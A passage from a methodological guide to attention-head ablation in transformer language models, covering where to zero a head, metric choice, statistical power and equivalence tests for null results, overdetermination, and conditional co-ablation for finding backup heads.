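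$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} + 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first head contributes (2, 4) and the second (3, −3), which sum to (5, 1). Zeroing the first head before the projection correctly leaves (3, −3). Zeroing the first coordinate after the projection leaves (0, 1), which removes the second head's 3 and keeps the first head's 4.

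The mistake is easy to make because the code still runs. In GPT-2 small, 12 heads of width 64 feed 768 numbers into the projection, and 768 numbers come out. The code can take a slice of 64 from either side, but only a slice of the input belongs to a single head. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) replace head outputs before the projection for this reason in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a study of a transformer for tabular data. Li and Janson have another reason to do so when they optimise a constant, because a head of width 64 can write to only 64 dimensions of the stream, while a constant inserted after the projection could write to the others.

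Even on the correct side, the slice can have the wrong boundaries. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) warns against assuming that a head's width is the width of the stream divided by the number of heads. Suppose the stream is 2,560 wide and the layer has 32 heads of width 128, so 4,096 numbers enter the projection. Dividing 2,560 by 32 gives slices of width 80, and the second slice would contain 48 numbers from the first head and 32 from the second. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids this error by computing the slices from the actual width of the projection's input.

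Many current models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several query heads share keys and values. *PeekKV* (2026) lists Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen among them. Two 7-billion-parameter models in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) have 28 query heads per layer but only 4 sets of keys and values. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and its own block of the output matrix, so zeroing z_h still removes one head. Zeroing the value vectors zeroes the output of every query head that shares them. In the models of *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), which have 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads, knocking out one key-value head replaces four query-head outputs. If the layer has a single key-value head, the same operation replaces all 16. A paper that reports removing "one head" has to specify whether it was a query head or a key-value head, or readers can't compare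 its base rate with any other.

Heads in a group may do similar work, which is a reason to remove them both individually and together. *A Implies B* (2024) replaced the outputs of single heads in Mistral-7B, then of groups of four. In layer 9, replacing heads 24 to 27 together had a large effect, although heads 25 and 26 had scored only somewhat above zero individually. After also examining their attention patterns, the researchers added those two heads to the circuit. But replacing four outputs changes more than replacing one, so a larger group effect alone is not evidence that the heads duplicate each other.

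The experimenter also has to choose which token positions to ablate. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ablates heads at every position, because ablating only at the last one would miss whatever a head writes at an earlier position for later layers to use. Li and Janson make one exception, skipping the start token when they ablate with zeros. Its vector is the same for every prompt, so it holds no information to remove, and other heads may use it as an attention sink.

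### What to measure

Accuracy is the easiest measure to explain and often the least sensitive. Imagine a head that adds 2 to the margin between the right answer's logit and the only serious rival's. Removing it has the same effect inside the model on every prompt, but most measures register a different amount depending on where the margin started:

| Margin before and after | Probability of the right answer | Increase in loss | Answer |
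|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 99.8% → 98.2% | 0.02 | Right → right |
| 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% | 1.00 | Right → wrong |
| −4 → −6 | 1.8% → 0.2% | 1.98 | Wrong → wrong |

The first row shows a *ceiling effect*, because the model gives the right answer such a high probability that losing some support for it has little visible effect. The third shows a *floor effect*, because the answer was already wrong and accuracy can't fall further. Accuracy changes only in the middle row. The loss, here the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, still rises clearly at the floor but changes little near the ceiling. Only the *logit difference*, which is the margin itself, falls by 2 in every row.

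On the Mary task, the average margin of about 3.5 logits makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Removing a head that adds one logit to that margin could still leave the right name about 12 times as probable, with no change in accuracy on a typical prompt. The paper treats the logit difference as a better measure than accuracy for judging such interventions.

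Probability also can't fall below zero, so it can hide the effect of a suppressing head when the answer's probability is already low. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran GPT-2 small on altered Mary sentences in which the original answer was no longer right, then restored one head at a time to its output on the original sentence. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Restoring head 11.10, which suppresses the name, lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.022. Detection required a fall of 0.027, but the probability averaged only 0.03 to begin with. They therefore missed the head when they measured probability, but detected it when they measured the logit difference. When they used three unrelated names in the altered sentence, the starting probability was 0.0005,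 and they missed both suppressing heads when measuring probability.

The logit difference has weaknesses as well. It ignores a head that raises both names equally, so it can help explain how the model chooses between the names but not why it produces a name at all. It can also improve when the model prefers the wrong answer, because indiscriminate damage then brings the two logits closer together. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately. For a behaviour without two obvious candidate answers, the KL divergence from the intact model covers the whole vocabulary, although it also registers changes unrelated to the behaviour. All these numbers come from the same runs, and storing them together takes little space.

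An average over ordinary text can hide a specialised head. Researchers usually measure loss in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and losing 0.5 nats means that the right token's probability falls by about 39 per cent. Suppose removing a head costs 0.5 nats on 2 per cent of tokens and nothing on the rest:

$$0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.01$$

The average loss rises by only 0.01, or about 1 per cent in perplexity, so a sweep with a threshold of 0.02 would classify the head as unimportant. If the removal also lowered the loss by 0.01 on all the other tokens, the average would hardly move. Using more text makes the estimate of 0.01 more precise but not larger. Naming the relevant tokens beforehand, such as second occurrences of a name, and reporting the loss on them separately from the rest solves this problem. Choosing the tokens after seeing where the loss rose most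 would exaggerate the effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measures loss on 10,000 web documents and also splits it by position, which helps if an effect depends on how much text came before.

### An audit of one experiment

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) measures the effect of the projection mistake. Huang found the mistake in an existing piece of code and compared that code's results with those of a correct ablation on GPT-2 small.

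Huang made 200 prompts, each containing four common words, a full stop and the first three words again. The model had to copy the fourth word. Huang used half the prompts to select heads and kept the other half for testing. For each of the 144 heads, Huang zeroed either the correct slice before the projection or the slice with the same number after it, and measured how much the log-probability of the fourth word fell.

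The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The average disagreement was 0.067 nats per head, about a sixth of the effect of the correctly selected heads, although Huang calls the two comparable. Removing the average head had an effect of only about 0.03 nats, so for most heads the error was larger than the effect Huang was trying to measure.

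Accuracy would have been a poor measure on both tasks in the study, because the intact model copied the right word 99.5 per cent of the time and scored 0.0 per cent on the unrelated comparison task, sums of two numbers up to 20. Huang used log-probability for both, and reports that it stays informative near the ceiling. It did here because the model gave the right word a typical probability of only about 44 per cent, which was enough to rank it first. With a more confident model, log-probability would also have changed little, as in the first row of the table above.

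Using the correct cut, Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects: three in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. On held-out prompts, removing these heads one at a time had an average effect of 0.412 nats. Huang then drew a thousand random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and a thousand sets from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051 nats. No set in either group had an average effect as large as that of the selected five, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with a thousand draws.

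This confirms only that the effects were not due to chance in the first hundred prompts. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical on the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the top five heads from one half were nearly certain to outrank random heads on the other.

To test whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, against an average of 0.011 for random sets of heads (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. The 0.139-nat difference implies that removing these heads had an effect of about 0.27 nats on arithmetic, two-thirds of the effect on copying. Heads in the first layers feed every later layer, so general disruption is a plausible explanation.

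The comparison task makes the result harder to interpret. GPT-2 small can't add these numbers, so there was no working arithmetic to damage, and the log-probability of a correct sum may respond to changes that have nothing to do with calculation. A task the model can do would have been a better control. Mean ablation would also have helped, by showing how much of the damage came from removing a constant that later layers depend on. Huang lists the lack of mean ablation and the use of a single data split as limitations.

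Huang repeated the analysis on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads. The wrong cut again gave effects unrelated to those of the correct cut (r = 0.001) and five different heads. In this model, the selected heads did have a specific effect on copying (a difference of 0.492 nats, p = 0.001), so the lack of specificity applies to GPT-2 small and this pair of tasks, not to head ablation in general. The near-zero correlations come from only two closely related small models and one artificial task, and could be higher elsewhere. But the algebra behind the projection mistake applies to any transformer that mixes its heads with an output matrix.

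### What to fix before running the experiment

- **The cut.** Zero one head before the output projection and check that its slice is the only part of the projection's input in that layer that changed. Then remove the intervention and check that the original logits return. Record whether "head" means a query head or a key-value group, and which token positions the cut covers.
- **The replacement.** Choose it to fit the question, and for a mean, name the prompts that went into it. Plan a second replacement for any head that will feature in a claim.
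- **The measure.** Run the intact model first to see whether it is near a floor or ceiling. Use at least one continuous measure, and specify the tokens on which the head should matter.
- **The comparison.** Choose an unrelated task that the model can do, and set aside fresh prompts for testing the selected heads. Decide on the threshold and the number of prompts before looking at any head's effect.

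## What a null result supports

An experimenter can ablate a head at the right point in the model, choose a sensible replacement value, measure the logits and still find no effect. How much less likely this makes it that the head matters depends on how likely an effect seemed beforehand and how often the experiment would miss a real one. It also depends on what "matters" means, because an ablation tests whether the head is necessary, and a head can take part in a computation without being necessary to it.

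### How far a null should move belief

Let an "effect" be a total effect of at least some stated size. Without a stated size the word is useless, because removing almost any head changes the logits slightly. The calculation needs three probabilities. The *prior*, π, is the probability before the experiment that the head has such an effect. *Power* is the probability that the test detects the effect if there is one. The *false-positive rate*, α, is the probability that the test reports an effect if there isn't one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an effect after a null result:

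$$P(\text{effect}\mid\text{null})=\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{power})}{\pi\,(1-\text{power})+(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen heads have an effect, a test with power 0.5 and α of 1 per cent would miss 50 of them and correctly give a null for 891 of the other 900. So 50 of the 941 nulls, about 5 per cent, would come from heads that do have an effect. The table adds two cases in which the head was chosen because of earlier evidence, such as a suggestive attention pattern. All the priors are illustrative.

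| Head | Prior | Power | Belief after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Nominated by earlier evidence | 50% | 0.5 | 34% |
| Nominated by earlier evidence | 50% | 0.9 | 9% |

After a null result at power 0.5, there is still a 34 per cent chance that the nominated head has an effect, which is too high to drop the head from consideration. Raising the false-positive rate to 5 per cent would increase that chance only to 34.5 per cent, although the rate matters a great deal for positive results.

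A null result multiplies the odds of an effect by (1 − power)/(1 − α), so readers who disagree about the prior can still agree on how strong the evidence is. This factor is about 0.5 when power is 0.5 and about 0.1 when power is 0.9.

### Correcting a count for missed effects

A sweep over comparable heads can supply the prior. But the share of heads with a detected effect, *q*, is not the share with a real one, because the test misses some effects and reports a few that don't exist:

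$$q=\pi\cdot\text{power}+(1-\pi)\,\alpha \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \pi=\frac{q-\alpha}{\text{power}-\alpha}$$

Michel and colleagues found 8 of 96 heads significant with α at 1 per cent, so *q* is 8.3 per cent. The true rate is about 8 per cent if their test had a power of 0.9 and about 15 per cent if it had a power of 0.5, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which is right. If the 96 heads are a sample from some larger class, chance adds more uncertainty. The 95 per cent interval for *q* is then roughly 4 to 16 per cent, and at power 0.5 the true rate could be between about 7 and 30 per cent.

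Statistical power also differs from head to head, because large effects are easier to detect than small ones. So most of the effects a sweep misses are close to the smallest size that counts.

### The smallest effect the test could detect

It is tempting to estimate power from the result itself. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warn against this, and a null shows why. The calculation would take an observed effect near zero as the true one, and any experiment has little power to detect an effect near zero. A better approach is to ask how large a true effect would have to be for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this *minimum detectable effect*. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level it is

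$$\delta_{\min}=(1.96+0.84)\times \text{SE}\approx 2.8\times\text{SE}$$

SE is the standard error of the average per-item difference between the ablated and intact models. When the measure is accuracy, an item contributes to that difference only if ablation flips its answer between right and wrong. If a share *f* of *n* answers flip, SE is approximately √(*f*/*n*).

With 1,000 items and 5 per cent of answers flipping, SE is 0.0071 and the smallest detectable effect is about 2 percentage points. With 10,000 items it is about 0.6 points. In the smaller test 50 answers flip. If the removal does no systematic harm, about 25 of them should go each way. A loss of 2 points means that 35 go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as standard for paired answers, compares those two counts:

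$$\chi^2=\frac{(35-15)^2}{35+15}=8$$

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The counts vary by chance, so a true loss of 2 points will sometimes produce a smaller gap than 35 to 15. In about one experiment in five, the gap will be too small to be significant.

The calculation depends on comparing the same items in both runs. An experimenter who treated the runs as two unrelated samples, each about 80 per cent accurate, could detect only losses of 5 points or more. This pairing is especially useful in ablations because the two models give nearly the same output. Card and colleagues estimate that a test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75 per cent power to detect a difference of one BLEU point between translation systems. Michel and colleagues found that removing a single head sometimes made a statistically significant difference of only a fraction of a point, probably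 because most of the translations hardly changed.

The formula can understate the smallest detectable effect when items are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which would also triple the smallest detectable effect. A thousand prompts made by putting different names into 20 templates could have the same problem. Using a continuous measure can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the change in logit difference from removing a head has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, 200 independent prompts are enough to detect an average change of 0.1.

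### Showing that an effect is small

Researchers often conclude that an effect is absent because the test was not significant. Lakens (2017) wrote *Equivalence Tests* as a practical guide to correcting this error. *Making 'null effects' informative* adds that no statistical procedure can confirm from a sample that a difference is exactly zero. However, the data can support the claim that the effect is smaller than some limit.

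In *equivalence testing*, the experimenter chooses δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and tests two hypotheses, that the true effect is +δ or more and that it is −δ or less. Rejecting both supports the conclusion that the effect lies between −δ and +δ. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within that range. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the usual 95 per cent interval corresponds to a test of whether the effect differs from zero.

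Suppose two experiments give these results:

| Items | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Loss of accuracy (90% interval) | Effect of 2 points ruled out? | Effect of 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 | 23 | 0.4 points (−0.8 to 1.6) | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 275 | 225 | 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.9) | Yes | Yes |

The first loss is not significant, but the true loss could still be more than one point. The second is significant, though demonstrably smaller than one point. A reader who saw only "not significant" and "significant" would probably draw the wrong conclusion about which head mattered less.

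The experimenter should set the limit according to the claim under test, before seeing the data. If someone claims that a margin of 3.5 logits depends mainly on one head, showing that ablation reduces the margin by less than 0.35 is more than enough to refute the claim. The same limit would be far too large for testing whether the head makes a small but consistent contribution.

Some researchers don't choose a limit below which an effect counts as negligible, and instead report the tightest bound their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study with more than 11,000 paired trials, enough that even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that such a bound excludes only larger effects and does not show that the remaining ones are negligible. Where the bound is wide, the paper calls the result inconclusive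 instead of null.

### Four readings of the same null

Huang argues that the result of a single-head ablation always needs other evidence to support it, whether or not it shows an effect. A null result has four common explanations, and the experimenter can test each one by checking its predictions.

| Reading | What it predicts | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle head | The head writes almost nothing on these prompts | Measure its output in the intact model, then try other kinds of text |
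| Compensated head | Its direct effect is clearly larger than its total effect, and later components change when it is gone | Repeat the ablation with later components held at their intact outputs |
| Diluted effect | There is a small, consistent loss, or a large one on a few tokens | Add prompts, and measure separately the tokens named in advance |
| Insensitive test | Removing a head known to matter also has no visible effect | Run the same code and measure on such a head |

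The check in the last row should be done first, because the other readings assume that the test works. The known head used in that check has to resemble the one under study. Quirke, who moves a head's activations from one run to another, does not treat every failed transfer as evidence of absence. Of the two successful comparison cases, one came from a toy model, and neither matched the attention-based behaviour in the real models.

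A finding that a head is idle applies only to the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and lack of effect when ablated as an irrelevant head. No measurement of that head in the intact model can distinguish the two cases, so finding a backup requires removing the heads it backs up.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) reports a near-null result that shows how hard the choice can be. The study examined how Pythia models distinguish the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Its score, R², measures how well the distances between a model's vectors for the word predict human ratings of how related the two meanings are. Rivière and Trott picked heads that attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning, disabled them, and compared the drop in R² with the drop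 from disabling other heads in the same layers.

In the 14-million-parameter model, disabling the nominated heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than disabling the comparison heads, from a final score of 0.15. In the 410-million-parameter model, the extra drop averaged 0.001 across layers, and there was no reliable drop in the best layer, which scored 0.52. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function, which is plausible because it has 16 times as many heads.

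The result also has other possible explanations. The six nominated heads are in layers 1 to 6, and the damage faded towards the end of the network, so later layers may have rebuilt the distinction. Each head may also make a small separate contribution. The intervention was also rather mild, because Rivière and Trott altered the matrices that determine where a head attends instead of removing its output. A head with its query and key matrices set to zero can still write an average over the sentence, and in "She liked the marinated lamb" that average includes "marinated". The clear effect in the small model shows that the method can work, but not that it is equally sensitive in the large one.

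### Overdetermined causes

Even a tight null result from a sensitive test rules out only the claim that the head is necessary. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it, removing one throw at a time would show no effect from either.

Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) repairs the test in two ways. First, the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls these variables the witness set. Second, a cause may consist of several events together, provided no smaller group of them passes the test.

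This definition classifies the two toy models from the first section differently. In the model where B sends its signal only when A is gone, B's actual value is 0. If we hold B at 0 and remove A, the output drops from 1 to 0, so A is a cause even though an ordinary ablation gives a null result. Researchers do something very similar when they hold later heads at their outputs from the intact model.

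In the model that outputs the larger of two equal signals, B's actual value is 1. If B is held at 1, the output stays at 1 without A. Only A and B together meet Halpern's definition of a cause, so each is part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under his definition. A head can therefore be part of the cause of a behaviour even though removing it alone changes nothing, whatever the experimenter holds fixed.

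The definition is disputed, and Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) recounts an objection by Rosenberg and Glymour about an obedient gang. The leader and his followers each do enough to kill the victim, but the followers act only because the leader does, and the definition makes the leader the only cause. A similar case could arise with heads if A writes enough of a signal to saturate the output and also makes a later head B write the same signal. Removing A stops both heads from writing the signal, so under the definition A alone is the cause and B is not even part of one. But B writes the signal in the intact model, so a description of the circuit should include it.

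Mueller considers two reasons not to worry about overdetermination. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller replies that networks may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, so the missed causes would be a biased sample. The second is that networks are continuous, so ablating even a duplicated head should have some effect. That is often true, but researchers usually count only effects above a threshold, and this effect may fall below it. Mueller suggests adding the opposite intervention, which puts a head's active output into a run where the head is normally inactive and checks whether the behaviour appears.

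A null result is stronger evidence against a head being necessary than against it participating. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a nominated head has a 50 per cent chance of participating, that 30 per cent of participating heads are necessary, and that the test detects 90 per cent of necessary heads. A null result then lowers the probability that the head is necessary from 15 to about 2 per cent, but lowers the probability that it participates only from 50 to about 42 per cent.

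### The objection that the claim can't be refuted

The possibility of self-repair seems to make a localisation claim unfalsifiable. A researcher could treat damage from removing the head as confirmation and explain a lack of damage by saying that the network repaired itself, so no ablation could count against the claim.

The objection is correct if self-repair is merely assumed. The 42 per cent above depends on assuming that most participating heads are unnecessary, and anyone can explain away a null result by assuming enough compensation. But compensation can be tested. If other heads are making up for the loss, their outputs must change after the removal, and preventing that change must bring the loss back. Gong and colleagues confirmed this for the name movers. After removing them, they held the heads that the method had identified as backups at the outputs they had in the intact model,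 and the margin between the two names fell sharply.

The response should also depend on which heads the experimenter removed. Gong and colleagues checked this with the matched sets of three heads mentioned earlier, the 16 closest matches among 5,000 random ones. When they removed the real name movers, their method ranked a known backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time. When they removed the matched sets, it did so 40 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. If any disturbance of that size had brought out the same heads, that would have been evidence against the explanation.

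Ahmad and colleagues' fitted lines predicted responses at two doses left out of the fit, with a typical error of 9 per cent of a unit's range of response. They could also partly predict the strength of a response from the model's weights, by comparing the direction in which an early neuron writes with the direction a later unit reads. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in each of the four models. An experimenter could therefore list likely compensators before removing anything.

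These tests are less demanding than they sound. The two new doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would fit fairly well. The line also needed separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, it predicted Mistral's responses worse than a constant would have (R² of −0.41). The weight-based measure tracked the unit's ordinary contribution about as well as it tracked the response. Still, a unit could fail the test, since some showed no reliable response.

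Compensation by the rest of the network is not a plausible defense of every claim that a group of heads matters. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) proposed a group of heads in the language model OLMoE as a circuit because they tended to be active together. Removing the group changed the loss by over five standard deviations more than random removals did, but the model improved. Low statistical power is a poor explanation for such a result, and the paper rejects the group as a circuit that the model depends on. To defend even the weaker claim that the group takes part in the computation, someone would have to argue that the rest of the network more than made up for the missing heads on average. Rushing and Nanda saw such overcompensation on some tokens, but claiming that it happens on average is much stronger than claiming ordinary repair.

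The objection is still partly right where the tests are weak. An early head may have no direct effect to compare with its total effect, and someone who believes the head matters can always propose another undiscovered backup. Researchers can limit this problem by naming, before the ablation, the components they expect to respond and the result that would make them give up the claim. Researchers who explain a null result by compensation also concede that the head is not necessary.

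### Wording for a report

A useful report of a null result states the replacement, the prompts, the interval and the limit, and claims no more than these support. "Head 20.7 plays no role" is too strong for any of the cases below, and "head 20.7 is redundant" doesn't tell the reader which case applies. The numbers are invented.

| Finding | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The interval is too wide | "Mean ablation of head 20.7 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points (90% interval −0.8 to 1.6; 1,000 items). The interval includes losses above our 1-point limit, so the result is inconclusive." |
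| The effect is small | "Mean ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.02 (90% interval −0.03 to 0.07; 500 prompts). This rules out an effect of 0.1, our limit before the experiment. On these prompts, the behaviour does not need the head when the rest of the model is free to respond." |
| The head is idle | "The head's output on these prompts was 2% of the layer average. The null gives no evidence that another head does the same work, and the head may be active on other text." |
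| Other heads compensate | "The head's direct effect was 0.5 logits, but ablating it lowered the logit by only 0.1. With heads 21.3 and 22.8 held at their intact outputs, the drop was 0.4. The head participates, and these two heads make up for most of its loss." |

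## Removing heads together to find the ones that take over

Removing heads one at a time may not reveal which heads make up for a lost one, because a backup head can have no effect on the output until the heads it replaces are gone. Experimenters therefore have to remove heads together, but there are too many combinations to try them all, and removing enough heads damages any model.

### A silent backup looks like an irrelevant head

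The proof by Gong and colleagues in the previous section, that a dormant backup can look like an irrelevant head, rests on a very small example. Let *q* be 1 while the known heads are working and 0 once they are gone. Two other heads, *b* and *n*, each send a signal of 1, and the output is

$$\text{output} = q + (1-q)\,b$$

The irrelevant head *n* doesn't appear in the formula, so removing or scaling it never changes the output. While *q* is 1, the second term is zero whatever *b* sends, so removing *b* or turning it slightly up or down changes nothing either. Both heads send signals of the same size, so a check for idle heads would not tell them apart. Once *q* is 0, the output equals *b*, and removing *b* reduces the output to zero.

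The proof covers only measurements of one head at a time. Comparing heads in the intact model can still give hints about which ones are backups, because a backup may be active on the same prompts as the heads it could replace.

### Interactions between heads

Let Δ(A) be the loss of performance when head A is removed, and Δ(A, B) the loss when both A and B are. The *interaction* is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

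$$\text{interaction} = \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

The toy models from the first section show what its sign means. The last row adds a model in which B only passes on what A sends.

| Model | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two signals, both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B sends 1 only when A is gone | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sum of two signals, both 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
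| B passes on A's signal of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

We would expect a positive interaction if the heads can compensate for each other's removal, though it doesn't distinguish between the first two models. A negative interaction is typical of a chain, where removing either head alone breaks the connection.

For a larger set, the same calculation subtracts all the single losses from the joint loss. Testing every pair can still miss redundancy. If any one of three heads can do a job alone, removing heads has no effect until all three are gone.

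Testing larger sets soon becomes impractical. Gong and colleagues took 180 seconds in total to ablate the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, using 48 prompts on a single GPU. At that speed, all 523,776 pairs would take about 26 hours, and all 178 million sets of three would take about a year.

### Four heads that retrieve a codeword

The calculation is manageable when the experimenter already has a small set of heads in mind. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, May 2026) gives an example from a model with 51 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Some of the training passages contain "The secret code is" followed by one of 512 possible codewords, which the model must repeat later in the passage.

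Xu singled out four of the 16 heads in the first layer by following their outputs during training. At first, each head's output at the question was almost the same for every passage, but it began to vary with the passage as the model learned the task. When the model has to answer, these heads attend to the codeword 42 to 95 times as strongly as to a typical other position. Xu then replaced head outputs with zeros and measured accuracy on 2,000 passages and the loss on ordinary text.

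| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy | Drop in accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – | 1.706 |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 1.712 |
| 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 1.740 |
| 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 | 1.715 |
| 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 | 1.725 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 | 0.692 | 1.823 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 7 (matched set) | 0.847 | −0.004 | 1.802 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 0.714 | 3.963 |

The drops from removing each of the four heads alone add up to 0.366, but removing them together causes a drop of 0.692, which is 1.9 times as large. The interaction is the difference, 0.326. Someone who removed only head 3 would have seen a drop of about one percentage point and might have dismissed it.

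Accuracy can show an interaction even when the heads' contributions simply add, so this result doesn't establish the redundancy Xu describes. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 3 logits, and two heads each contribute 2 of them. Removing either head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −1, and the answer is wrong. Accuracy falls by 0, 0 and 1, an interaction of 1, while the lead falls by 2, 2 and 4, an interaction of zero. The table shows that the four heads matter together. Repeating the removals with a logit measure would show whether any of them compensates when another is removed.

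A second network, trained with a different random seed, shows why the joint run is worth doing. Removing four heads in its last two layers lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, and removing first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 lowered it to 0.251. Removing both groups should leave accuracy near 0.25 if the late heads depend on the early ones, but little accuracy if the two groups contribute separately. Xu's table doesn't include that run, so either explanation is possible.

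### Conditional co-ablation

Knowing some of the heads that do a job also makes it practical to search for their backups. *Conditional co-ablation*, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, removes the known heads and looks for others whose effects have grown. It has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits.
2. Ablate each of the other heads alone and record how much the logits change.
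3. Ablate all the known heads together and record the logits again, as a new reference.
4. Keep the known heads ablated, ablate each other head in turn, and record the change from the new reference.
5. For each head, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

If *S* is the set of known heads and *u* is a candidate, the score is

$$\text{score}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - E(z_0 - z_u)$$

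Here z_0 is the intact model's list of logits, and the other subscripts say which heads are missing. *E* turns a list of logit changes *v* into a single size:

$$E(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

The weight p_i is the intact model's probability for token *i*, so *E* is the variance of the logit changes, with more weight on likelier tokens. Raising every logit by the same amount makes *E* zero, as it should, because such a shift doesn't change the softmax output.

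Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers and each has a probability of one half. Removing a head from the intact model lowers one logit by 0.2, which gives a size of 0.01. Removing the same head after the known heads are gone lowers that logit by 0.6, which gives a size of 0.09. The head's score is the difference, 0.08. A head whose removal has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

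For GPT-2 small with three known heads, this takes 284 passes over the prompts, or less than six seconds on a GPU. For Llama-3.1-8B it takes about six minutes. The method doesn't have to test every combination because step 4 measures a total. With two known heads *s* and *t*, the candidate's effect after both are removed is its original effect, plus its interaction with *s*, plus its interaction with *t*, plus the part that appears only when all three are gone. The separate terms can't be recovered from this total, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

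The method can also miss backup heads that can substitute for each other. If either of two heads can replace the known ones, removing just one in step 4 has no effect because the other is still there. Both would score zero, and you would have to remove them together to find them.

### How well the method finds known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the Mary task in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three name movers and eight backups. They gave the method the name movers and used it to rank the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head outside those eight. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

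| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

There are 1,064 ways to pair one of the eight backups with one of the other 133 heads, and an AUC of 0.941 means that the backup ranks higher in about 1,001 of those pairs. The third row shows why the subtraction matters. Heads that are important for other reasons still have large effects after the name movers are removed, and they take up many of the top places in the list.

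Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight known backups are in the method's top eight, and about six are in its top 20. This may be partly because the score squares the effect sizes, which favours heads whose effects were already large. In the two-name illustration, an effect that grows from 1.0 to 1.1 scores 0.0525, while one that grows from 0 to 0.4 scores 0.04. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them put all eight backups in the top 20 and raised the AUC to 0.984, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

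Backups can also be identified in the intact model more accurately than the AUC of 0.665 suggests. That is the best result among the standard scores that rate each head by its estimated effect on the answer. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, the AUC was 0.93. Ranking them by attention to the right name gave 0.96. These backups already read the name and together contribute 0.57 logits to the margin, so they aren't silent in the sense used in the proof. However, the attention ranking requires knowing what the backups should read, and neither ranking tests whether a head's effect grows.

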